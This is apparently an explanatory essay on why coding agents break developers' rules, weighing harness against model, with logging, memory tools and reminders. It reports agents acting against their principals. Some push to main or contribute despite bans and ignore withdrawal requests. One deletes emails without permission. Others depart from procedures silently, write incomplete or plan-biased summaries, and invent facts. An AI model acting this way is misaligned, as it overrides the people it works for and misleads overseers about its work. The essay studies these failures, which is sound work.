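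The two meanings of "root cause" lead to different answers here. Anthropic could have removed the conflict by taking the path out of the prompt, or trained the model to put a user's explicit ban above a default. The user could do neither, and rewording the rule was unlikely to help because it already named the banned folder.

This is one user's account of one session, and nobody reran the session without the plan-mode prompt. chrispicht also reports that Claude broke a second rule by launching three agents in parallel without asking. chrispicht blames built-in prompts for this too, but quotes none that called for it. Claude may have failed to follow the rule without any prompt causing it.

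In the version of Claude Code that Xu and Wu tested in October 2026, the harness introduced context files with the statement that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior". If chrispicht's session included the same statement, one part of Claude Code's own text supported the user's rule and another contradicted it.

Experiments disagree about which source models usually follow. Ding and colleagues staged conflicts between a system prompt and a context file, and the eight models they tested followed the system prompt in 61.1% to 94.4% of cases. The sample was small. The percentages fit 17 or 18 runs per model, probably from six tasks with three runs each.

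A larger pilot in *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), covering nine models and 889 usable runs, found that system prompts, context files and user requests had about equal influence when rules conflicted. All three had more influence than the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions for particular jobs). Huang and colleagues swapped the two conflicting rules between sources, so neither source benefited from having the more appealing rule. Ding and colleagues do not describe such a swap, so some of the advantage they found for system prompts may have come from what the prompts required. However, Huang and colleagues used only four pairs of rules, and both teams tested models that are now old.

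### Changing only the harness

In the most carefully controlled test of the harness, Huyut (2026, *The Harness Is the Model*) ran four open models in five harnesses on 156 cases at a simulated bank. In one harness, the model had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them all in its context. In another, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect. Huyut measured how often the agent handled a case correctly, without breaking a rule or refusing something the rules allowed.

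The best and worst harnesses for a given model differed by 1.9 to 11.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 to 7.7 points between the best and worst models in a given harness. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. This suggests that the best model depends on the harness, but the test for this fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

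In every harness, the agents mishandled about three in ten cases involving a customer's right to withdraw from a loan, mostly because they miscounted days against a 14-day limit. The reviewer did not help, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistakes. These were failures of skill, so a clearer rule or a more obedient model might not have prevented them either.

There is less evidence for coding agents. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex in two harnesses, OpenCode and Cline. It completed almost the same share of tasks in both, but satisfied every rule in 12.3% of tasks with OpenCode and 9.2% with Cline. The difference is about 11 of 358 tasks and could be chance. Wen and colleagues compared eight models in Claude Code and OpenCode and found that the harness substantially affected compliance. The ranking of the middle and weaker models also changed between the two harnesses.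 Ding and colleagues also report large differences between harnesses, but they gave each harness different tasks, which may explain the differences.

Other studies measure whether agents complete their tasks, not whether they follow rules. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three harnesses with two models and found that each harness had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. This is good evidence that a harness can itself cause failures.

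The size of the effect varies greatly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one benchmark on which five harnesses running the same model differed by 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same harness differed by 16.8 points. On another benchmark it cites, five harnesses running the same model differed by 27.4 points. These ranges depend on which harnesses and models the researchers chose, because including one very poor harness makes harnesses look more important, and the same is true of models.

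### How much depends on the model

The argument that the cause lies in the model begins with a well-established premise, that compliance changes with the model under the same harness. Compliance differed between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and between the two open models in qwen-code when the rule came with a reason. McMillan also found a difference between two earlier Claude models given the same context file and version of Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7% of functions and Opus 4.6 marked 54.9%.

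Opus 4.6 was the more capable of those two models, so greater capability does not guarantee better compliance. Between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, though, the more capable model complied more often. A developer can't assume an upgrade will help and has to test the new model on the rules that matter.

McMillan also tried Opus 4.7, which marked 82.0% of functions when it wrote any code. But Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code, which also turned on adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model adjusts how much it reasons. The improvement could have come from the model, the new version or the setting. Developers who upgrade a model and a harness together have the same trouble telling which change made the difference. The harness can also change while the model stays the same, as it did with the Claude Code faults Anthropic described in April 2026.

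The broadest comparison is the main part of Huang and colleagues' study, which gave 12 models the same 60 coding tasks. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules. On rules that went against what models tend to do without instructions, all 12 scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower than they did overall. Some apparent compliance is therefore the model's usual behavior.

The gaps between individual models in that study are unreliable, because a language model judged most of the results and a different judge agreed with it on only 62.1% of a small sample. But largely the same rules were hard for all the models. On average, a model's success rates across the rules had a correlation of 0.80 with the group's (1 would be a perfect correlation). Switching models would therefore do little to improve compliance with many of the hardest rules. Those rules may be badly written, or current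 training methods may leave all the models with the same weaknesses.

Compliance can also depend heavily on how a rule is worded. Across four wordings, Sonnet 5's compliance varied by 54 points, about as much as the largest difference between the two Claude models, while Opus 5's varied by only 14. If other models follow this pattern, better training will make careful wording less important. For now, a developer with a weaker model should try rewriting a rule before concluding that the model can't follow it.

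Neither change eliminated the failure. The best combination that Tsuchida and colleagues tested, Opus 5 with a direct order, still left at least one function unmarked in 22% of sessions. The rule was a single clear sentence at the end of the file. A newer model might do better, but a developer who already uses a good model and clear wording will have to change the harness to improve further.

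## Logging: what session records reveal about the cause

Logging helps a developer notice broken rules and narrow down the causes before rewriting a rule or changing the harness, but it does not change how an agent behaves. In April 2026, two developers used thousands of session logs to argue that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic later found three faults in its harness. Those faults explain much less of the decline in the logs than their timing might suggest.

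### Tracing a broken rule

Claude Code deletes session logs after a few weeks by default, so a developer who wants to compare this month's sessions with last winter's has to extend the retention period in advance.

When an agent pushes to main despite a rule against it, the developer first needs to know whether the rule was in the context. Claude Code's `/context` command lists what the context holds, including context files, although Anthropic notes that the list omits files in subdirectories, which load only on demand. If the file did load, the cause may lie in the model even when the instruction is clear. Opus 5 broke a clear one-sentence rule in 22% of sessions in Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, so Anthropic's guide puts too much weight on wording when it suggests that the problem is probably how the instruction is written.

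An agent can load an instruction without acting on it. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (2026), Claude Code loaded the added context-file instructions in every session and usually, but not always, opened the files they referred to.

If the developer gave the rule in conversation, the next step is to find any summary that compaction produced. If the summary omits the rule and the agent then pushes to main, compaction may have caused the failure, but a session can also go wrong after compaction for other reasons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends blaming lost context only when the log supports it, since the agent may have ignored text that was still available.

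The log also lists the agent's tool calls in order, which usually makes it possible to identify the action that broke the rule. The accidental push in Karakun is an exception, because the push did not appear in the recorded command. Claude Code can also export a log of what it allowed and blocked, but according to Anthropic, older versions do not record some of the actions blocked by company-installed hooks.

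An agent's closing summary is a poor substitute for the session log. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026) describes a study of 5,851 sessions by Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich. The summaries mentioned about one in eleven of the agents' actions. Their descriptions also shifted back towards the original plan, most strongly when the agent had abandoned it. The researchers do not call the summaries false, because their validation check failed.

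*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex on the same detailed procedure. In the first run, Claude departed from it three times without telling the operator, and Codex never did. Claude's changes may have been sensible, since they corrected mismatches between the procedure and the computing environment, but an operator who read only the summary would not have known about them.

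After using the log to narrow down the possible causes, the developer can test those that remain. Claude Code has a safe mode that turns off context files, hooks, memory and most other customizations. If the problem disappears in safe mode, one of those customizations caused it.

### Thousands of sessions with Claude Code

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's public bug tracker, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The issue's title was "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates".

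Ben Vanik wrote on the forum Hacker News that the analysis was his, though many accounts credit it to Laurenzo, who works with him on an open-source compiler. Vanik had Claude Opus 4.6 produce it from his own logs and published a copy as benvanik, under the title *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The logs cover January 30 to April 1 and contain 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are passages of reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts.

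| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The project's CLAUDE.md had more than 5,000 words. Vanik reports that in the later sessions, Claude used abbreviated variable names that the file banned, such as `buf` and `len`, and left comments about code it had removed. The rules were in the context, so these look like instruction-following failures. However, the report gives only examples of them, and its figures measure how Claude worked rather than how often it broke written rules.

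The closest thing to a count of broken rules came from a hook that Vanik wrote. At the end of each turn, it searched Claude's message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known limitation", which Vanik associated with breaking the project's rules about finishing work. If it found one, it made Claude keep working. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, and never before then.

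The report's hits total 149 when counted by category and 176 when counted by day, but either total works out to roughly nine or ten a day.

The zero before March 8 is a bigger problem, because it may only mean that the hook did not exist yet. Vanik added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and the report doesn't say when he installed the hook or whether he ran it on older logs. Claude had behaved this way before March 8. The same report counts six earlier occasions when the user had to correct it for dodging responsibility, compared with 13 afterwards.

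The count also depends on the phrases chosen. The script flags any message containing "pre-existing" or "existing bug", even if the agent is correctly reporting a fault that predates its work. Vanik's rules assumed that all tests passed before Claude made its changes, which isn't always true. *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* reports that in half of 30 sessions, Claude Code proposed a file listing known test failures. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports no false positives for the hook, but Vanik describes no check for them.

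### How much the work had changed

The fall in reads per edit is harder to dismiss, but the baseline is small. The report's percentages imply that Claude made about 1,160 edits in the first period and nearly 15,000 in the third, although the two periods were almost the same length. The weekly ratio started at 21.8 reads per edit, based on only three days of data, and fell to 6.3 a week later, which suggests that it varies a lot with the work.

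Vanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the compiler. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. Subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work, made 26% of the requests in March. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the report may have counted that as an edit to an unread file.

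The report's most dramatic comparison, an 80-fold increase in requests to the model from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, is probably wrong. Its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks of the data alone. That would be more than ten tool calls per request, compared with fewer than two in March, so the February count is probably missing most of the requests.

Claude Code may still have become worse. User interruptions rose more than sixfold between the first and third periods, after adjusting for the number of tool calls. But someone supervising ten sessions may interrupt for different reasons than someone supervising two, and the logs can't separate that effect from a change in the agent.

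### What Anthropic said at the time

Vanik blamed a reduction in thinking. Each thinking block carries a signature, and in blocks where both were visible, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the thinking. From the signature lengths, he estimated that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by late February. Anthropic began hiding thinking from the logs in March, which he took as an attempt to conceal the reduction.

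Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the issue and posted the same text on Hacker News as bcherny. He said hiding the thinking affected only the display. Hiding it also kept it out of locally stored logs, so Claude might have concluded from those logs that no thinking had happened.

Cherny pointed to two other changes. Adaptive thinking became the default on February 9 as part of the Opus 4.6 launch. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks overall, from high to medium. Cherny told users who wanted more thinking to raise the effort setting.

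Users complained that they had not known about the lower default (Fortune, 2026), although Cherny said a dialog box had announced it. Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing power caused the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

Cherny changed his explanation after reading five session transcripts that another user had submitted. He found that every request had already used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had given too little reasoning to the turns with invented facts, and he suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated. The user tried this and reported more poor results.

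Anthropic's records of the effort setting ruled out one explanation, and the missing reasoning suggested another. Users could not have done the same with their local logs if those logs no longer contained the thinking.

### Three faults in the harness

On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

The first was the lower default effort, which Anthropic had chosen because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks.

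The second was a bug. The harness normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the model has a record of why it made each change. To save users money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the harness deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of its reasons, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

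The third was an addition to the system prompt. To make Claude less wordy, Anthropic told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no problem in weeks of internal tests, but both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the addition on one evaluation in a later, broader set.

The dates show how little of Vanik's data these faults can explain.

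| Change | In force | Could it explain Vanik's figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Only the later and smaller part of the fall in reads per edit |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Only the last week of data, and none of the hook's hits |
| Limit on length | April 16 to April 20 | No, because Laurenzo had already filed the issue |

In the two full weeks before March, Claude made 2.8 and 3.2 reads per edit, so more than three quarters of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had happened before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Vanik's estimates of thinking length also show no visible drop when the default changed. The median was about 560 characters at the start of March and 600 after March 12.

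The lower default may not have applied to Vanik, who wrote on Hacker News that he had been running Claude at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. Vibecodehq quotes Laurenzo as saying that no combination of effort settings they had tried changed Claude's tendency to take the easiest path.

Even where lower effort did apply, it probably had little effect on the balance between reading and editing. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared effort levels for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks. Between the extra-high and medium settings, reading and exploring actions fell from 27.1 to 17.8 per run and file changes fell from 8.3 to 6.1, so the ratio of reading to changes fell by only about a tenth. Vanik's nearest equivalent measure, research actions per change, fell by about two thirds.

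Lower effort made Opus 4.8 much less likely to check its work. It inspected its changes after the last edit in 66.8% of runs at extra-high effort and 24.1% at medium. Opus 4.6 may have responded differently, but a similar effect could explain why users noticed worse results after March 4.

The biggest fall in Vanik's data remains unexplained. It came soon after Opus 4.6 replaced an earlier model and adaptive thinking became the default. Vanik's tables don't separate sessions by model, so the fall could reflect the new model, adaptive thinking, a change in his workload or some combination of these. Anthropic's account does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

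### A cause outside both arguments

The three faults Anthropic described lay in the harness, not the models, as Willison concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). But that conclusion does not explain everything users reported. Some people on Hacker News described the same problems with Claude models in other harnesses, and changes to Claude Code could not have caused those.

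The three faults still complicate the dispute between tooling and training, because Anthropic had to fix them in its own part of the harness. A user's hook could have forced Claude to keep working, but it could not have restored the deleted reasoning or removed a sentence from Anthropic's system prompt. Retraining would not have repaired the faults either, because the model never received the deleted reasoning, and a model that followed instructions more faithfully might have kept even more strictly to the harmful length limit.

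The lower effort level was the only change that users could undo, by changing a setting. *Thinking Depth Regression* reports setting the effort level to high in a settings file, so that a later change to the default would have no effect. This precaution is easy, but it only works for behavior that the vendor lets users control.

Changes to the harness may also matter less with newer models. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Opus 5 passed 34 of 45 difficult tasks with a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in control runs with a current release. The test measured whether the agent finished its tasks, so an older harness could still affect how well the agent follows rules.

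### Why the model chose an action

Logs show what an agent did more clearly than why it did it. GPT-5.4 found no clear cause in the log for about a quarter of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied. *Failure as a Process* (2026) points out that the same visible error can come from very different causes.

Researchers have built programs that find the step where a session went wrong. *TrajAudit* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error and comes with 102 annotated failures for testing such programs. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compares failed and successful runs to find where they diverge. It concludes that this helps people inspect and compare runs but does not explain exactly why a particular run failed.

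A log of the model's reasoning is not enough to establish why it failed, because the reasoning may omit what influenced the model. In an older Anthropic experiment that a Hacker News commenter quoted in reply to Cherny, researchers gave models hints and confirmed that the models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Reasoning can still be useful evidence. One developer in the same discussion said reading it often revealed an instruction missing from the prompt, and another said it helped explain where Claude had gone wrong.

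A developer who suspects that an agent has become worse can get better evidence by rerunning the same tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a check of this kind from October 2026, done before new experiments were added to results from July. The check repeated 18 tasks with two Claude models under a newer version of Claude Code and found no sign of drift, although it could have missed changes of up to about 30% in one case. Repeating the same tasks rules out a change in the work as the cause of a change in the results, which Vanik's logs could not do.

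## Memory managers and repeated reminders

If a log shows that a rule was missing from the context, a memory manager may help by loading the rule in every new session. Some developers also set up reminders that add a rule to the context again at every prompt or whenever the agent seems likely to break it.

An agent can break a rule such as "never push directly to main" for three reasons: nobody saved the rule after the last session, the harness did not load the file containing it, or the model had the rule in its context and pushed to main anyway. A memory manager helps only in the first two cases, where the rule was missing from the context.

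### How a correction gets back into the context

Suppose a developer tells Claude to stop pushing to main. According to Anthropic, Claude decides whether the correction is worth keeping for later sessions. If it is, Claude writes a note in the project's memory folder and lists it in an index, MEMORY.md. At the start of the next session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less. It doesn't load the notes, so Claude has to open them when they seem relevant.

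CLAUDE.md depends less on the model's judgment, because the developer writes the rules and the harness loads the whole file at the start of every session. The harness also rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction. But rules for particular files or subfolders enter the conversation when Claude opens a matching file, and Anthropic warns that compaction summarizes them away with everything else. They return only when Claude next works on a matching file.

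*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, reports that Cline and Gemini CLI save learned rules, while Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions. OpenCode saves entire sessions so that users can resume them.

Reminders can be more selective than memory. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that checks for eight situations between steps, such as finishing with items left on the to-do list. When it detects one, it adds a short reminder as the newest message in the context. OpenDev's developers had noticed that agents drifted from instructions in the system prompt in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. They attribute this to the model paying more attention to recent text. They say reminders helped but give no figures. They also capped the number of reminders, because one that appeared at every step became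 noise and sometimes trapped the agent in a loop.

### Lessons that nobody saved

In *Your Agent Doesn't Have a Capability Problem. It Has a Memory Problem*, Saville (2026) describes telling an agent to write down a lesson whenever someone corrected it. In three days of active use, the agent wrote down none. Saville then had a separate program extract lessons from each day's summary. The program saved 11 lessons one night, but only 4 after a day that Saville thought should have produced 20, because the summary left out most of the corrections.

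Saville's third version reads full transcripts and puts each lesson in the file the agent opens for that kind of work, such as a deployment guide. A week later, it checks whether the mistake has come back. Saville reports that this version works but doesn't say how many mistakes it has prevented.

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents failed to save lessons. Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code each wrote code with a security flaw, saw the failing tests and tried to fix it. In a new session, on tasks prone to the same type of flaw, they reintroduced it in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. Their memory features were on, but none had saved the fix.

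When Guo and colleagues asked for a note, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases. On variants of the original task, these notes cut the rate of the flaw from 36.7% to about 15%. On other tasks with the same type of flaw, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Nearly half of the notes named functions or fields from the original task, so they read more like records of one repair than general rules. All three agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6, and other models may be better at deciding what to save.

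### Lessons saved but not loaded

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a programming task and a memory store containing four relevant notes. In one run, Claude had tools for looking up the notes and guidance on using those tools, but it never looked up a note in 114 turns. In two other runs, hooks injected a list of notes at the start and a warning about a file when Claude first opened it. The list had room for only three of the four notes. Claude completed the task in every run, including those without any memory, so the experiment shows how to get notes to the model but not that they improve its work.

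Saha also tested what repeated compaction does to information that exists only in the conversation. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten facts once and then went through 108 compactions. The facts were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries, including the first. In a second run, the harness injected the facts from a store after each of 138 compactions, and they arrived intact every time.

Compaction may be especially likely to drop rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch far more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover its goal and progress from the project's files, but many rules exist only in the conversation.

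In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which is not about programming, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. Compaction dropped the condition, and the agent deleted ten emails. The paper proposes extracting such constraints and keeping them separate from the summary. This method retained more than 90% of the constraints, and agents then complied 93.4% to 96.3% of the time in three controlled settings. When compaction causes the failure, restoring the text can fix it almost completely.

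### What a model cannot infer

Memory is most clearly useful for facts about a project that are not in its code. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a test repository had two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Agents in a new session always chose the wrong module without memory and always chose the right one when the decision was in memory, whether they ran on a leading Claude model or the small Haiku 4.5. There were only five runs per model, but the result is unsurprising, since a model could not have learned this team's decision from training.

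*PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) argues more broadly that repeating failed repairs is "not a model-quality problem" but a problem of architecture. Malo and Qiu's tool logs each failed repair and can warn an agent before it edits the same file again. They evaluated it on 207 events from their own work in ten projects and estimated how many tokens (the units of text that models process) it saved. This is weak evidence that the tool prevents repeated mistakes. Still, a model has no record of a repair someone tried last week unless the harness supplies one.

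The benefit is smaller when the lesson concerns how to do a task. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested an agent on 185 tasks it had previously got wrong. Saved lessons raised the share it solved three times in a row from 9.7% to 18.9%, so it still failed most of the tasks at least once. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a small Gemma 4 model that lost earlier findings when its context filled up. The model solved 47 of 98 tasks with a reminder of its last finding and 48 without. About a fifth of the tasks had a different result when rerun with nothing changed, so a developer who tries a memory manager on a handful of tasks can easily mistake luck for an improvement.

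### What developers report

In *Why Your AI Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes*, Nyechiel reports success with stored corrections. The agent kept guessing people's names from their email addresses, so Nyechiel saved a rule telling it to look the names up, along with the reason and what to do if the lookup failed. After Nyechiel had added dozens of such rules and regularly checked them for contradictions, most sessions needed no corrections. This is an impression rather than a count, and changes in the model or the work could explain part of the improvement.

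Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion while building an app with Claude. A program that should have marked concerts as live failed because it misread the format of their dates. The next day, Claude copied the bug into a related feature and undid part of the earlier repair. Its next repair fixed only one of the two features. Meiklejohn's CLAUDE.md grew to more than 500 lines, mostly in response to such incidents, but Meiklejohn counted no mistakes that Claude's memory had prevented.

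In much of this story, Claude had failed to save the relevant lesson. Meiklejohn mentions adding a rule about checking how code behaves only after the date bug had returned, and the bug's last appearance came from an incomplete repair made before the rule. When Claude later merged a change without waiting for tests and pushed another directly to main, it had saved no memory of the earlier incident. Meiklejohn regards memory tools as stopgaps until models can learn, and still expects Claude to ignore the notes it has since written. That may be right, but the incidents described don't establish it.

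The tally of zero is also hard to interpret, because a rule that works usually leaves no incident to count. In *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), Takase's team reports 19 cases in which agents had begun to redo work that the team had already settled. A person caught 14, automatic checks caught five, and written rules caught none. In a later correction, the team explained that it had found the cases by searching for places where a person had corrected an agent, so the search could not have found mistakes that a written rule had prevented.

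The main part of that study measured how often the relevant rule was already in the context when an agent failed. The team, a two-person calligraphy business, uses about a dozen specialized AI agents, all running on Claude. AI models searched about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026 and classified roughly 1,900 failures that had been caught.

The needed rule or fact was missing in 0.6% of failures from conversations the team selected by keyword, and in 2.8% of those from the remaining conversations. It was fully loaded in about 91% of failures. However, the labels are unreliable. The team reports that the quoted evidence fully supported only 44% of them, although a second, stricter search led to a similar broad conclusion.

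Judging by the figures, writing more rules would have prevented few of the remaining failures. But even if every label were correct, the figures would not show that agents often ignore rules. The business's agents loaded a large rulebook at the start of each session, so most failures would involve a rule they had loaded, even if they followed nearly all of the rules.

A separate test gives some evidence that the rules worked. It used 192 replays of real situations in which agents had failed, run on three models with and without the relevant rule. The most capable model repeated the failure in 9% of replays without the rule and 3% with it. If the six groups were the same size, that is about three failures in 32 replays without the rule and one in 32 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

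### Reminders that worked and then stopped

Spence measured the effect of reminders more carefully than most practitioners. The reminders were about skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs), which agents can easily overlook. Codeminer42's *stop putting best practices in skills* reports that agents invoked them only 6% to 66% of the time.

In *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*, Spence tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 prompts, running each prompt twice in each of five setups. Results from three of the setups show how much the form of a reminder matters.

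| Reminder added to each prompt | Correct skill loaded, first run | Correct skill loaded, second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| One line telling Claude to use matching skills | 13 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Steps requiring a written yes or no for every skill | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

The one-line reminder made almost no difference. The longer one probably worked because Claude had to consider each skill before doing anything else. On 24 harder prompts, some of which needed no skill, its accuracy was 75%.

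In *How to Make Claude Code Follow Hook Instructions*, Spence reports that the longer reminder worked for months before Claude began to skip it in March 2026. The session logs contain four complaints about this from March 17 to 20. Spence then added a line to CLAUDE.md to make the hook's instructions mandatory. Claude still skipped the reminder after that, though less often, and Spence gives no figures for the change.

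The test had allowed Claude only one turn and 20 seconds per prompt, so it could not measure whether the reminder would keep working later in a session. The model or the harness may also have changed. Anthropic's lower default effort setting was in force at the time, although it had begun about two weeks before the first complaint. Whatever the cause, a reminder that works today can stop working even if the user changes nothing.

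### Rules that add a step and rules that say stop

Whether a reminder works also depends on what the rule requires. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, by Yang, He and Zhou, tested rules that open-source projects had written for AI contributions. Some require contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks before submitting. Others reserve a step for a human or ban AI contributions.

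Four agents worked on 106 issues from 49 repositories. Without help, they opened the file that contained the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs, excluding projects where the harness loaded the rule automatically. Yang and colleagues then tried three kinds of help: a general sentence in AGENTS.md about complying with the project's AI policy; the exact rule in the same file; and, after a failed run, feedback naming the broken rule and requesting a corrected submission. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

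| Rule | No help | General reminder | Exact rule | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | no estimate | 0–33% |
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

Quoting the exact rule raised disclosure from 40% to 76% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and from 37% to 77% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. It made no real difference to OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes wrongly credited the work to Claude, which the researchers counted as a violation.

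The ban had almost no effect even when it was in the context. With the exact ban there, GPT-5.5 refused to contribute in 3 of 30 runs, and the other agents never refused. There are no estimates for reminders about leaving a step to a human, probably because most of those projects already had the rule in a file that the harness loaded. If so, the agents had the rule and ignored it in every unaided run, although each agent had only nine or ten runs.

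Yang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an agent can add a disclosure or run a test and still deliver its code, but has to give up the code to obey a ban. They suggest that training may reward agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. The feedback results fit this explanation. When a message quoted the ban and asked agents to withdraw their contributions, they did so in only 13 of 117 runs. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, refused in all 30 of its runs.

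Even so, reminders don't always get agents to follow a rule that adds a step. Quoting the rule about required checks barely changed how often agents ran them. Telling agents they had skipped a check worked far better, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's rate from 4% to 100%. Agents seem to run a missing check once someone points it out, but a standing instruction may not be enough to make them run it unprompted.

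The ban also conflicted with the task of fixing an issue. Models in Ding and colleagues' experiments usually followed the user's request over the context file, so an agent that ignored the quoted ban may have been putting the user first. It might also have reasoned that a fix on the user's own machine was not yet a contribution, since the researchers treated commits and a pull-request description as a submission. Neither explanation applies to the feedback runs, in which the latest message explicitly asked the agent to withdraw, so those runs are better evidence of a fault in the model.

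Some rules that demand restraint are easier to follow than this one. A user who tells an agent to wait for permission before deleting emails is limiting their own request, and the agent can still finish the job later. The difficult rules are those that require the agent to leave a task undone. A test in which the ban came from the user would help show whether agents struggle with stopping or with conflicting instructions.

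### What better memory can achieve

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, separated delivering a rule to the agent from getting the agent to follow it. They used corrections from one developer's 32 long sessions to build 19 later tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent cleaned up files and followed a set workflow. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
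|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories chosen by Mem0, a memory manager | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus checks during the work | 70.1% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a better memory manager could do. If it delivers a share *d* of the relevant rules, and only delivery matters, the expected compliance rate is:

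55.0% × *d* + 31.6% × (1 − *d*)

Mem0's result corresponds to a *d* of about 0.47, as if it had delivered a little under half of the rules. Even perfect delivery would raise compliance only from 42.5% to 55.0%. Removing irrelevant rules did not help, so an overcrowded context is unlikely to explain the remaining failures.

That ceiling applies to rules that this developer had to repeat, which are probably harder than average. Zhou and colleagues got better results from giving the model rules as text in a test with simulated users planning trips. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 56.2% of its answers. With the relevant rules as text, the figure fell to 14.1%. The full system, which also checked and revised the answers, lowered it only to 12.6%. On another set of tasks, ClawArena, the same model still broke a preference in 55.5% of answers with the rules as text.

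Tools that supply only text therefore do depend on the model's compliance, but they can still help. Supplying a rule may be enough when the model readily follows rules in its context. If the model contributes despite a ban in its context, however, a more reliable memory won't fix the problem. A developer can find out which case applies by confirming that the rule is in the context and running the task several times. If the agent keeps breaking the rule, storing it in another file is unlikely to help much.

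## Hooks and gates that block an action

When an agent keeps breaking a rule that is already in its context, a developer can use a hook to block the action. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all support hooks. *Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex Hooks Explained* (van der Lee, 2026) points out that a hook, unlike an instruction, doesn't rely on the model to comply. But whether the agent then does the job properly still depends on the model.

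### How a hook refuses a command

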